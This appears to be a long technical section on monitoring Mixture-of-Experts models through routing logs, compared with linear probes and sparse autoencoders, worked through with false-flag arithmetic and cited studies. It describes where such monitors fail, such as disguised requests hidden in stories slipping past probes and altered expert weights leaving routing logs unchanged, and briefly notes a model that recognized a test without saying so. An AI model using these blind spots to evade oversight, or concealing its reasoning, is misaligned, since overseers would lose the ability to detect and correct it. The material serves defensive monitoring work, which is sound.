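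Language can also change expert use. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured the share of tokens on which each expert is active in a given language or task and subtracted the share in a baseline. Most differences were close to zero or slightly negative, but a few experts had large positive ones. For a Qwen3 model, an expert counted as specialized if the difference exceeded 0.3, so an expert active on 5% of baseline tokens would have to be active on more than 35% of tokens in the language. If the reference contains only English recipes, a recipe in Bengali could trigger a flag just because of its language.

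Splitting the reference by language solves this but requires far more text. With 50 topics, ten languages, and separate records for prompts and answers, the operator would need 1,000 references, or ten million texts at 10,000 per reference.

### Why average activity is not enough

After training with REX, a method that moves a domain into new experts, the new experts received an average of at least 65% of the routing mass on biology text, compared with at most 20.2% on general text. These averages separate the collections of text, but they don't provide an error rate for single requests. Jin and colleagues averaged over up to 512 passages per collection, each at most 2,048 tokens long, and did not report how much the results varied between passages.

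An average of 20% on general text could arise in different ways. If every text were close to 20%, a threshold of 50% would flag none. But if four texts in five were at 5% and the fifth at 80%, the average would also be 20%, and the same threshold would flag one text in five.

The passages also came from the collections that Jin and colleagues used to train the router, so the gap may be smaller on new text. An operator would need to measure the new experts' share on individual requests, including requests about related subjects such as medicine.

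### Scoring a text and setting the threshold

A simple score is the share of reference texts with activity at least as high as the new text's. If $z$ is the physics group's activity on the new text and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are its values on the reference texts for the same topic, the score is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : z_i\ge z\}}{n+1},$$

where the symbol # stands for the number of reference texts that meet the condition. Suppose the reference contains 9,999 recipes and the group is at least as active on four of them as on the new recipe. Then $p$ = 5/10,000 = 0.0005, and a monitor that flags scores below 0.001 would flag the recipe. To find physics text on which the group is unusually inactive, the operator counts the reference texts with activity at or below $z$ instead.

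This score doesn't assume that activity follows a bell curve. Activity probably doesn't follow one, because routing mass can't fall below zero and short bursts can push it very high. But the texts should be similar in length, because the highest value tends to rise with length.

When a text's topic is uncertain, the operator can average the topics' scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the classifier gives a text a 70% chance of being about cooking and a 30% chance of being about chemistry, and the text scores 0.0005 as cooking and 0.2 as chemistry, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06. The monitor would raise no flag at that score.

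The operator will probably try several groups of experts and window lengths on the reference texts and keep those that work best. The false-flag rate on these texts will then underestimate the rate on new traffic, so the threshold should be set on a separate sample of traffic. That sample has to be large. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 normal requests would produce ten flags on average, but the count could easily fall anywhere from about four to 16. Someone should also read the flagged requests, because ordinary traffic may already contain real anomalies.

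Held-out traffic can't show how many anomalies the monitor misses. To estimate that, the operator could write a few hundred disguised physics conversations, mix them into test traffic, and count how many the monitor flags. The result would apply only to the kinds of disguise the operator thought of.

### Changes to the model

The reference describes one version of the model. In REX, training more than doubled the new experts' share of the routing mass on the same biology passages. A monitor using a reference from before the training would have flagged most biology text. This change was deliberate, and ordinary updates would probably cause smaller changes.

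Even a small shift matters when the threshold lies far out in the tail. Suppose activity follows a bell curve and the monitor flags the top 0.1%. If an update raises all values by half a standard deviation, the monitor will flag about 0.5% of normal texts, nearly five times as many as before. To detect such a shift, the operator can run a fixed set of texts through the old and new versions, as Jin and colleagues did, and rebuild the reference if the distribution has moved.

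Changes to the hardware or numerical precision could also affect the reference, because small numerical differences can change which experts are selected when they are nearly tied. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) added random noise to the input vectors of a Qwen MoE model and measured the overlap between the experts selected with and without it. The overlap was 0.94 at the lowest noise level and 0.53 at ten times that level. Replacing one expert out of four gives an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. Averaging over many tokens should make the group's activity more stable than its individual selections.

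### How many flags would be false

The number of false flags depends on how many tests the monitor runs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers with 256 routed experts each, or 10,240 in total. If a monitor tests every expert separately on every request, and each test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a normal request produces

$$10{,}240 \times 0.001 \approx 10$$

false flags on average. Nearly every request would therefore be flagged at least once if the tests were independent.

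The flags aren't independent. *RouteScan* points out that a layer always makes $TK$ selections for a text of $T$ tokens, so one expert can gain selections only if others lose them. Experts in different layers may also become active together. These dependencies make the flags cluster, but the average remains ten per request.

To get only one false flag per 100 requests, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million for each test. A reference set of 10,000 texts is far too small to set such a threshold. Choosing the physics group in advance and computing one score per request is easier. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives one false flag per 1,000 requests, but the monitor misses unusual activity in all other experts.

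False flags can still greatly outnumber real ones when anomalies are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are anomalous, $t$ the share of anomalies that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is anomalous, and that the monitor catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. A million requests then contain 100 anomalies, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests, so only 95 of 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. Reading every flag, at two minutes each, would take about 336 hours.

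For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, or 95 false flags per million requests. The 50 physics requests that the topic classifier mislabelled in the earlier example could account for more than half of those.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags to read. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 500 false flags would remain, so about 15% would be correct. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which might not be true if both use the same routing data.

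### Signals that a text is unfamiliar

Some routing signals require no examples of the anomalies they are meant to find. They are useful for recognizing text that no reference covers.

One possible signal is the router's confidence (its average highest softmax score), which fell when Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed 16 sequences of web text. They attribute the drop to training, which aligns the router with the directions in which the hidden states of ordinary text vary. Scrambled text fits those directions less well, so the router's logits are more nearly equal. The experiment doesn't give an error rate, and scrambled text is an easy case. A disguised physics conversation would be in fluent English and might not lower the router's confidence.

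A related signal is selection entropy, which is high when the router spreads its scores evenly over the experts. To test it, Li and Wicker fine-tuned Granite-MoE, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA. They then checked whether the entropy was higher on questions from other sets. Two of these sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, also contain school science questions. The others cover medicine and law.

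The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection entropy, ordinary router | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Selection entropy, learned temperature | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
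| Router-logit variance | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Selection entropy requires only the router logits, but the last two signals require changes to the model, so an operator can't calculate them from an ordinary model's logs. For the learned temperature, Li and Wicker added a small network that sets how much to flatten the router's scores for each token. For the logit variance, they added one that predicts a range of plausible logits instead of a single value, and measured the width of that range. Each network increased computation by about 1%.

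Even the better signals would miss most unfamiliar questions at a low false-positive rate. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions followed bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.68 would catch about 5% of unfamiliar questions at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 18%. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the figures may differ for ordinary conversations.

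Text can also be unfamiliar to a model without causing unexpected expert activity. For example, a legal question may be new to a model fine-tuned on school science but not involve physics. High entropy gives the operator a reason to distrust the reference for that text, but not necessarily to suspect the user.

### Detectors trained on labelled examples

Routing data is more informative when a detector can learn from examples of what it should find. Such a detector recognizes known categories rather than anomalies, so it may fail on kinds of problems that were not in its training data.

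In *Reading, Not Manipulating* (October 2026), Yang, Ding and colleagues trained a detector of unsafe requests for two MoE models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. The detector is a logistic regression on the router logits of all layers at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies each logit by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. For Qwen3-VL, it has only 6,145 parameters. The training data had 1,000 labelled examples in each of five categories, defined by whether the image, the text, and their combination were safe, plus 200 ordinary questions about images.

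The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 using separate validation data. Requests that score above it receive a fixed refusal before the model answers. With the detector, Qwen3-VL refused 5.5% of safe requests and Kimi-VL refused 12%, compared with 3% for each model without it. The table shows how often unsafe requests succeeded with Qwen3-VL in the two hardest categories. For the last column, the researchers left the category out of the training data.

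| Unsafe request | No detector | Detector | Detector trained without this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text each safe, combination unsafe | 50.5% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| Unsafe image, safe text | 84.5% | 14.5% | 83.4% |

The detector gave almost no protection against unsafe images paired with safe text when its training data had no examples of them. But it transferred without retraining to two other sets of unsafe requests, where no request succeeded with either model. A monitor for physics might similarly detect the disguises in its training data and miss a new one.

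The false refusals would also be a problem if unsafe requests were rare. With Qwen3-VL, about 96% of unsafe requests failed, averaged over the four unsafe categories. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates were the same in real traffic, fewer than 2% of refusals would be for unsafe requests.

The detector relied on information spread over many experts. With eight randomly chosen experts per layer, it refused 10.7% of safe requests on average, compared with 8.5% for the eight experts with the largest learned weights. With 64 experts per layer, the figures were 6.2% and 5.5%. An auditor who watches one small group may therefore miss much of the information. A probe on the model's hidden states did about as well, so the signal isn't unique to routing.

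In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (August 2026) built a detector of false statements in language models' answers. They had OLMoE and Gemma 4 answer questions about the news from 2024 and 2025, and GLM-5.1 marked the false passages by comparing the answers with reference evidence. They trained the detector on these labels, using routing data, expert outputs and two signals that are also available in dense transformers. They then tested it on questions from the first half of 2026 and on four other sets.

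The table gives the AUROC for whole answers, averaged over the five test sets. The spread of expert use is the probability that two selections drawn at random from a layer's record of the answer so far involve different experts.

| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Spread of expert use | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of the experts' outputs | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Hidden-state score, without routing data | 0.82 | 0.72 |
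| Best detector combining all signals | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Router entropy was slightly higher for false answers in OLMoE but lower for them in Gemma 4. A rule that flags high entropy would therefore be only weakly useful in OLMoE, and in Gemma 4 it would tend to flag true answers instead of false ones. The combined detector was more reliable, but it was less accurate at locating false statements, with an AUROC of at most 0.76 for individual tokens. It also tripled the time needed to generate an answer. GLM-5.1 labeled both the training and test data, so the results partly measure agreement with that model.

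Comparing labelled groups of prompts can also suggest which experts to watch. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded the routing of ten benign and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 32 layers of eight experts, 256 layer-and-expert pairs in total. Siddiky counted a pair as shared if its average proportion of the layer's selections differed by less than 5 percentage points between the groups. A pair with a larger difference counted as mainly active on one group if its average proportion there was at least 8%. By these criteria, 216 pairs were shared, 22 were mainly active on benign prompts, and 18 were mainly active on harmful ones.

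Siddiky chose both thresholds by looking at the same data, and with only 20 prompts, some of the 40 differences could be due to chance. Randomly reassigning the "benign" and "harmful" labels would show how many differences to expect by chance. The study doesn't test whether these experts can identify a new harmful prompt, so it provides candidate experts for a monitor but no error rate.

### Following up a flag

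Reading a flagged text takes less work than ablation, so it should come first. The log shows which tokens caused the score, and the passage around them often suggests an explanation. For example, a recipe may explain how heat travels through a baking tin, or the topic classifier may have mistaken a physics lesson about cooking for a recipe. If many similar flags appear at once, the operator should check for a recent change to the model.

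If the passage doesn't explain the activity, the auditor can rerun the request twice, once with the physics group switched off and once with an equally active control group switched off. If the physics-dependent words of the original answer become much less likely only when the physics group is off, the model was probably using that group to produce them.

Comparing newly generated answers is less reliable because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a follow-up experiment, Siddiky switched off five experts that were mainly active on benign prompts, and the number of refusals on 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. But the unaltered model refused 34 prompts in a separate run for a second experiment, so its own two runs also differed by 10 refusals. With the experts off, the model answered 18 prompts that it had refused before and refused eight that it had answered.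 A sign test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. Running both versions several times would help separate the effect of the experts from random variation.

### Changes that a routing log misses

An expert's weights can change without affecting the routing in its own layer, because the router selects experts before any of them run. If someone alters an expert in layer 20, that layer's router will still give the same text the same scores. Routers in later layers may score tokens differently because of the changed output, but if the altered expert is in the last layer, there are no later routers, and the routing log for that text will be the same as before.

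In the cleanup stage of REX, for example, Jin and colleagues changed expert weights in layers 7 to 9 of the biology version of Qwen3.5 and kept all routers fixed. Nothing before layer 7 had changed, so that layer's router must have selected the same experts as before for any given text, even though the layer's experts now computed something different. Routing in later layers probably changed, because the cleanup was designed to disrupt the hidden states of biology text.

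To detect such changes, an operator needs data on what the experts compute. Contribution norms provide some of this data, but they measure only length. In the worked example of the four-expert layer, expert 3 output (1, 0) with a routing weight of 0.73. If its output changed to (−1, 0), its routing weight and contribution norm would both stay at 0.73, but the hidden state after the layer would change from (3.19, 2.08) to (1.73, 2.08).

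Neuron activations can also fail to show a change. In the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, the cleanup altered only the final projection of the routed experts, which turns neuron activations into the output vector. In the first layer it changed, a given text would produce the same activations as before. Only the output vectors are certain to show every change in what an expert adds.

An operator can store output vectors for a fixed set of physics and general texts, since storing them for all traffic would take too much space. Comparing the stored vectors with new ones after every update helps to show how an authorized change affected the physics experts. An operator who controls the model files can also detect unauthorized changes by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight does.

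Neither check helps when an unchanged model receives an unusual input. Users can choose inputs that alter a model's routing, so the model may have used its knowledge of physics even if nothing was flagged.

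## How this compares with probing a dense transformer

A dense transformer has no routing to log, so an auditor who wants to know whether it is using its knowledge of physics has to look at the hidden states. Auditors usually train a probe, a small classifier, to recognize physics from them, but they can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and monitor the features that respond to physics. Both methods also work in MoE models, so routing data is only worth collecting there if it provides information that they don't.

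Monitors of this kind matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into reading activations directly. If a model solved a physics problem silently, its answer might contain little physics, and a classifier that reads only the text could miss the reasoning.

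### Training a linear probe

Building a physics probe takes five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one as physics or not physics.
2. Run them through the model and save each token's hidden state at one layer, often in the middle.
3. Train a logistic regression that turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability, $\sigma(v\cdot h+b)$, where $v$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$.
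4. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole text.
5. Choose the score that triggers a flag, using texts that played no part in training.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and training gives $v$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = −4. A token with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%. A token with the hidden state (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 4 = −4, which corresponds to about 2%.

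As in the tests for a specialized expert, the texts need matched styles, or the probe may learn to recognize LaTeX instead of physics.

Ordinary physics text is plentiful, but examples of disguised physics conversations would be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes detect spam and dishonest answers when trained on few positive examples. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of both. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept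 for a language model, so a subtle disguise might require more examples.

### Probes as monitors of real traffic

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which used the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Herbst and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5 as an example of an MoE model, so the experiments used a kind of model whose routing an operator could also log.

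The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted error on validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare. The table gives the error rates in percent for three probes and for a language model that reads the prompt. Ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each request in a story.

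| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe over 10-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

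The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all tokens, which hides a short request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Averaging can hide a burst of expert activity in the same way. Taking the highest moving average catches these attacks but also flags many harmless long prompts. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest score of any short window, avoids most errors of both kinds.

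None of the four monitors detected disguised content well. The attention probe missed 42.5% of the attacks hidden in stories, twice as many as the language model that read only the text. A monitor with access to hidden states may therefore still miss a physics conversation disguised as a recipe.

The advantage of probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, sending a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain. With 8% of prompts sent on, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as the language model.

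Anthropic built a similar system to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it answers. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all conversations. The trial doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

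This system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a classifier on everything. Hired testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get around it. In a separate comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A nuclear physics probe would probably have the same weakness, because most people who ask about fission are students or engineers.

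Both companies trained their probes on conversations labeled harmful or harmless. The probes detect harmful conversations, but neither study tested whether the model needed the information that the probes use.

### Watching physics features in an SAE

Training an SAE doesn't require labelled text, but an auditor then has to find the features that respond to physics. One SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for the dense model Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features, of which about 408 are active at a time. The auditor can monitor the physics features directly or train a probe on them.

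Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on hidden states. They trained several kinds of ordinary probe for each of 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They then added SAE probes and chose the best probe for each task on validation data. An SAE probe won in 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average accuracy on the test data. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when examples were few, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

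Probes built on chosen features did worse than ordinary probes when the text changed, such as when the researchers translated it into another language, partly because some of the features had little to do with the task. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which responded to mentions of scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on translated text by 0.024. An auditor who monitors physics features should similarly check what each one responds to.

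Some studies report good results with SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose the probes they compare against. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined information from several tokens, SAE probes at first seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once ordinary probes could also use several tokens.

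Artificial data allows a more direct test, because researchers know which features it contains. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs scored 0.72 in a probing test, while versions with partly random features scored 0.69. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), also on artificial data, the best SAE detected features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary linear probes. A model may therefore represent physics in a way that a probe could detect, even if an SAE has no physics feature.

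*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. The researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. Because a language model has to write each description, the method is better suited to examining a flagged passage than to screening all traffic.

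### Single neurons in experts and dense layers

A comparison by Herbst and colleagues suggested that neurons in MoE experts might be easier to interpret than those in dense models, even if probes on whole hidden states work equally well in both. They tested six MoE models and six dense ones with k-sparse probing, in which each probe reads only $k$ neurons. Their 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit.

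For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the property. They then scored every neuron $j$ in an expert or dense feed-forward network by the difference between its average activations on the two halves,

$$d_j=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[a_j\mid \text{concept}]-\mathbb{E}[a_j\mid \text{no concept}]\,\bigr|,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron that averages 2.0 on tokens with digits and 0.5 on others scores 1.5 and ranks above one that averages 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64, and tested it on a quarter of the tokens. They repeated this for every expert and every dense layer and reported the best result for each concept.

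The gap between MoE experts and dense layers was widest at $k=1$, where the experts were often already close to their best score. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B even though the dense model uses seven times as many parameters for each token. Among the MoE models, those that activate a smaller share of their experts tended to score higher. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth, but better than comparable dense models.

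The design favours MoE models in two ways. First, an MoE model has many more components from which to pick the best. Herbst and colleagues don't describe using separate data to pick it, so some of the chosen components may have scored well on the test tokens by chance. Suppose the best neuron in every component of every model identified a concept with a true accuracy of 80%. The table shows the best measured accuracy to expect from chance alone if tokens were spread evenly across experts and the errors were independent.

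| Model | Share of experts active | Components to choose from | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 25% | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

The dense model would come last and the sparsest MoE model first, even though their neurons were equally good. This doesn't prove that chance produced the real trend, because real components differ and the researchers measured F1 instead of accuracy. But the trend is only weak evidence that sparser models have clearer neurons until someone repeats the experiment with separate data for choosing components.

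Second, each expert's probe is tested only on tokens that the router sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge this filtering, but they balanced the classes before it and mention no rebalancing afterwards. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert contained digits, a probe that always answered "digit" would have an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample for a dense layer.

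The filter also excludes tokens that are not routed to the expert. If a text has 1,000 tokens with digits and 200 of them reach the expert, the expert's neuron could identify all 200 and get a perfect score, but a monitor based only on that neuron would miss the other 800. A fairer test would count those 800 as missed. It would also divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the MoE layer has experts.

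The experiment provides little evidence about physics, because none of the 58 concepts is a scientific subject and simple text patterns define most of them. A physics monitor also doesn't have to rely on one neuron, since a probe can use the whole hidden state with little computation.

### What a probe on router logits can detect

The router is a linear map, so it is possible to say exactly how a probe on router logits relates to one on hidden states. Let $h$ be the vector that the router reads, $R$ the router's matrix, and $s=Rh$ the logits. A linear probe on the logits has a list of weights $w$, one for each expert, and a constant $b$. Its score is

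$$w^{\top}s+b \;=\; w^{\top}(Rh)+b \;=\; (R^{\top}w)^{\top}h+b.$$

The right side is a linear probe on the hidden state with weights $v=R^{\top}w$, and it gives every token the same score as the original probe. A linear probe on the hidden state can therefore express everything that a linear probe on the same layer's router logits can.

Not every linear probe on the hidden state can be written as a probe on the router logits, because the weights $R^{\top}w$ are always a combination of the rows of $R$. Most directions of the hidden state don't affect the logits. If physics text differs from other text only in those directions, no probe on that layer's logits can detect the difference.

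In a small example, a model has two experts, a hidden state of three numbers, and a router with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Two tokens with hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both get the logits (3, 1). A probe on the logits with $w$ = (2, −1) gives both tokens a score of 5. The equivalent hidden-state probe has $v$ = 2 × (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, −1) = (2, −1, 3), which also gives both 5. A hidden-state probe that reads only the third number gives 0 and 1, so it can distinguish the tokens.

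The result applies only to the vector that enters the router, which in most models is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Logits from several layers depend on the hidden states from all those layers, so together they may contain more information than any single hidden state. Expert selections aren't linear in $h$, so a linear probe on selections can express some rules that a linear probe on $h$ can't. A more flexible probe on $h$ could learn the same rules, because the router computes the selections from $h$. A probe that can express a rule won't necessarily learn it, and with few labelled examples, a probe with 256 weights may do better than one with 2,048.

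In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had GPT-5.5 label each sentence of the model's solutions to math problems as one of six activities, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They then trained probes to identify the activity from a single token. The table gives the F1 averaged over the six activities.

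| What the probe reads | Numbers per token | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common activity) | 0 | 0.096 |
| Router logits, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

One layer's logits contained most of the information that a linear probe could find in a hidden state, in a sixteenth as many numbers. Logits from nine layers matched the best hidden state. The model's current activity is a different kind of property from a text's subject, so logits might not come as close to hidden states when the probe is for a subject such as physics.

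*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits each hidden state into a part that affects the router's logits and a part that doesn't. Across six models, a token's language, identity and position were mostly in the second part, which the router can't use. When tokens were similar in the first part, they more often shared a function despite different wording. If this also holds for physics, a probe on router logits might depend less on vocabulary than one on hidden states, but the study didn't test that.

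Information that one router can't read may also affect the next router. The unread part predicted the top expert in the next layer with 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the part the router reads. This helps explain why logits from several layers reveal more than logits from one.

A compressed hidden state can be a poor substitute for a routing log. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tried to recover OLMoE's expert selections from two equally sized summaries of its hidden state. It recovered 99.8% of the selected experts from the directions the router uses, but 66.9% from the hidden state's main directions. An operator who stores only the main directions may be unable to determine later which experts were active.

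### What routing data adds

Computation and storage give little reason to prefer routing data to a linear probe. The model computes its routing anyway, but a probe on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would add only about 4,000 operations per token to the roughly 6 billion the model already needs. The probe's score takes two bytes per token to store, while the model's expert selections take 320.

The routing log is more flexible, however. The operator can record it without labels, and an auditor can later search it for a subject that nobody had thought of. An auditor can't use stored physics scores to search for chemistry, so the operator would have to run the old texts again with a new probe. With the routing log, the auditor still needs labelled text to find out which experts activate more often on chemistry.

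Routing data also shows which parameters processed a token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a probe can show that information about physics is present but not which part of the model is handling it. The probe also doesn't show whether the model uses that information. For example, a model counting the commas in a physics paper may represent the subject even though the task doesn't require it.

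To test whether the model depends on what a probe reads, an auditor can remove the probe's direction from the hidden state:

$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

Removing the hidden state's component along the first probe in this section, $v$ = (2, −1), changes the state from (3, 1) to (1, 2) and lowers the probe's probability of physics from 73% to 2%. If the model's physics answers also get worse, the model probably relied on that direction. If they don't, it may have the same information in other directions or recover it in later layers.

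Selected experts need a similar test. In *Routes of Reasoning*, suppressing the experts most active during planning shortened Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions to 100 mathematics problems by 22%, while suppressing those most active during checking made the solutions 5% longer. An expert's association with an activity therefore didn't predict the effect of suppressing that expert.

Experts differ from probes most in what can be removed. An auditor can subtract a probe's direction from the activations while the model runs, but the parameters that produced the information remain. A developer can delete an expert's parameters, although emergent experts usually handle other subjects too. Deleting a module trained to hold one domain, such as one of GRAM's, affects other subjects less.

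### Using both in one model

In an MoE model, an auditor can use a probe to find passages about physics and then examine which experts affected its score. The change that an MoE layer makes to the score splits into one part per expert, just as an SAE feature on the layer's output does. Expert $i$ changes the score by

$$g_i(x)\; v\cdot E_i(x).$$

In the example of the four-expert layer, expert 1 added (−0.54, 1.08) to the hidden state and expert 3 added (0.73, 0). With $v$ = (2, −1), expert 1 lowers the physics score by 2.16 and expert 3 raises it by 1.46. The total falls by 0.70, from 1 to 0.30. This calculation applies to a probe that reads the residual stream before any rescaling, and any shared expert needs its own term. It can identify experts to ablate, but it doesn't account for how later layers use their outputs.

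SAEs can help explain why the router selected those experts. Lasy and colleagues predicted expert selections from the residual stream, and SAE features did better than an equal number of neurons or main directions. So an SAE may be useful for investigating a physics expert even if a linear probe is the better detector.

The table compares the three methods for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is using its knowledge of physics.

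| | Routing record | Linear probe on hidden states | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable models | MoE only | Dense and MoE | Dense and MoE |
| Cost for each token | No extra computation, but export and storage | One short calculation for each layer it reads | Thousands of such calculations, after expensive training |
| Labels needed | None to record; labelled text to find physics experts | Labelled text for every subject | None to train; descriptions or labelled text to find physics features |
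| What it detects | Which experts the router selected | Whether hidden states resemble those of physics text | Which learned features are active |
| Causal meaning | The experts ran, but the answer may not depend on them; ablation can test this | The information is present, but the model may not use it; removing the direction can test this | The same as for a probe; removing the features can test this |
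| Option of removal | Delete the experts, with likely damage to other subjects | Subtract the direction while the model runs; the parameters remain | Subtract the features while the model runs; the parameters remain |
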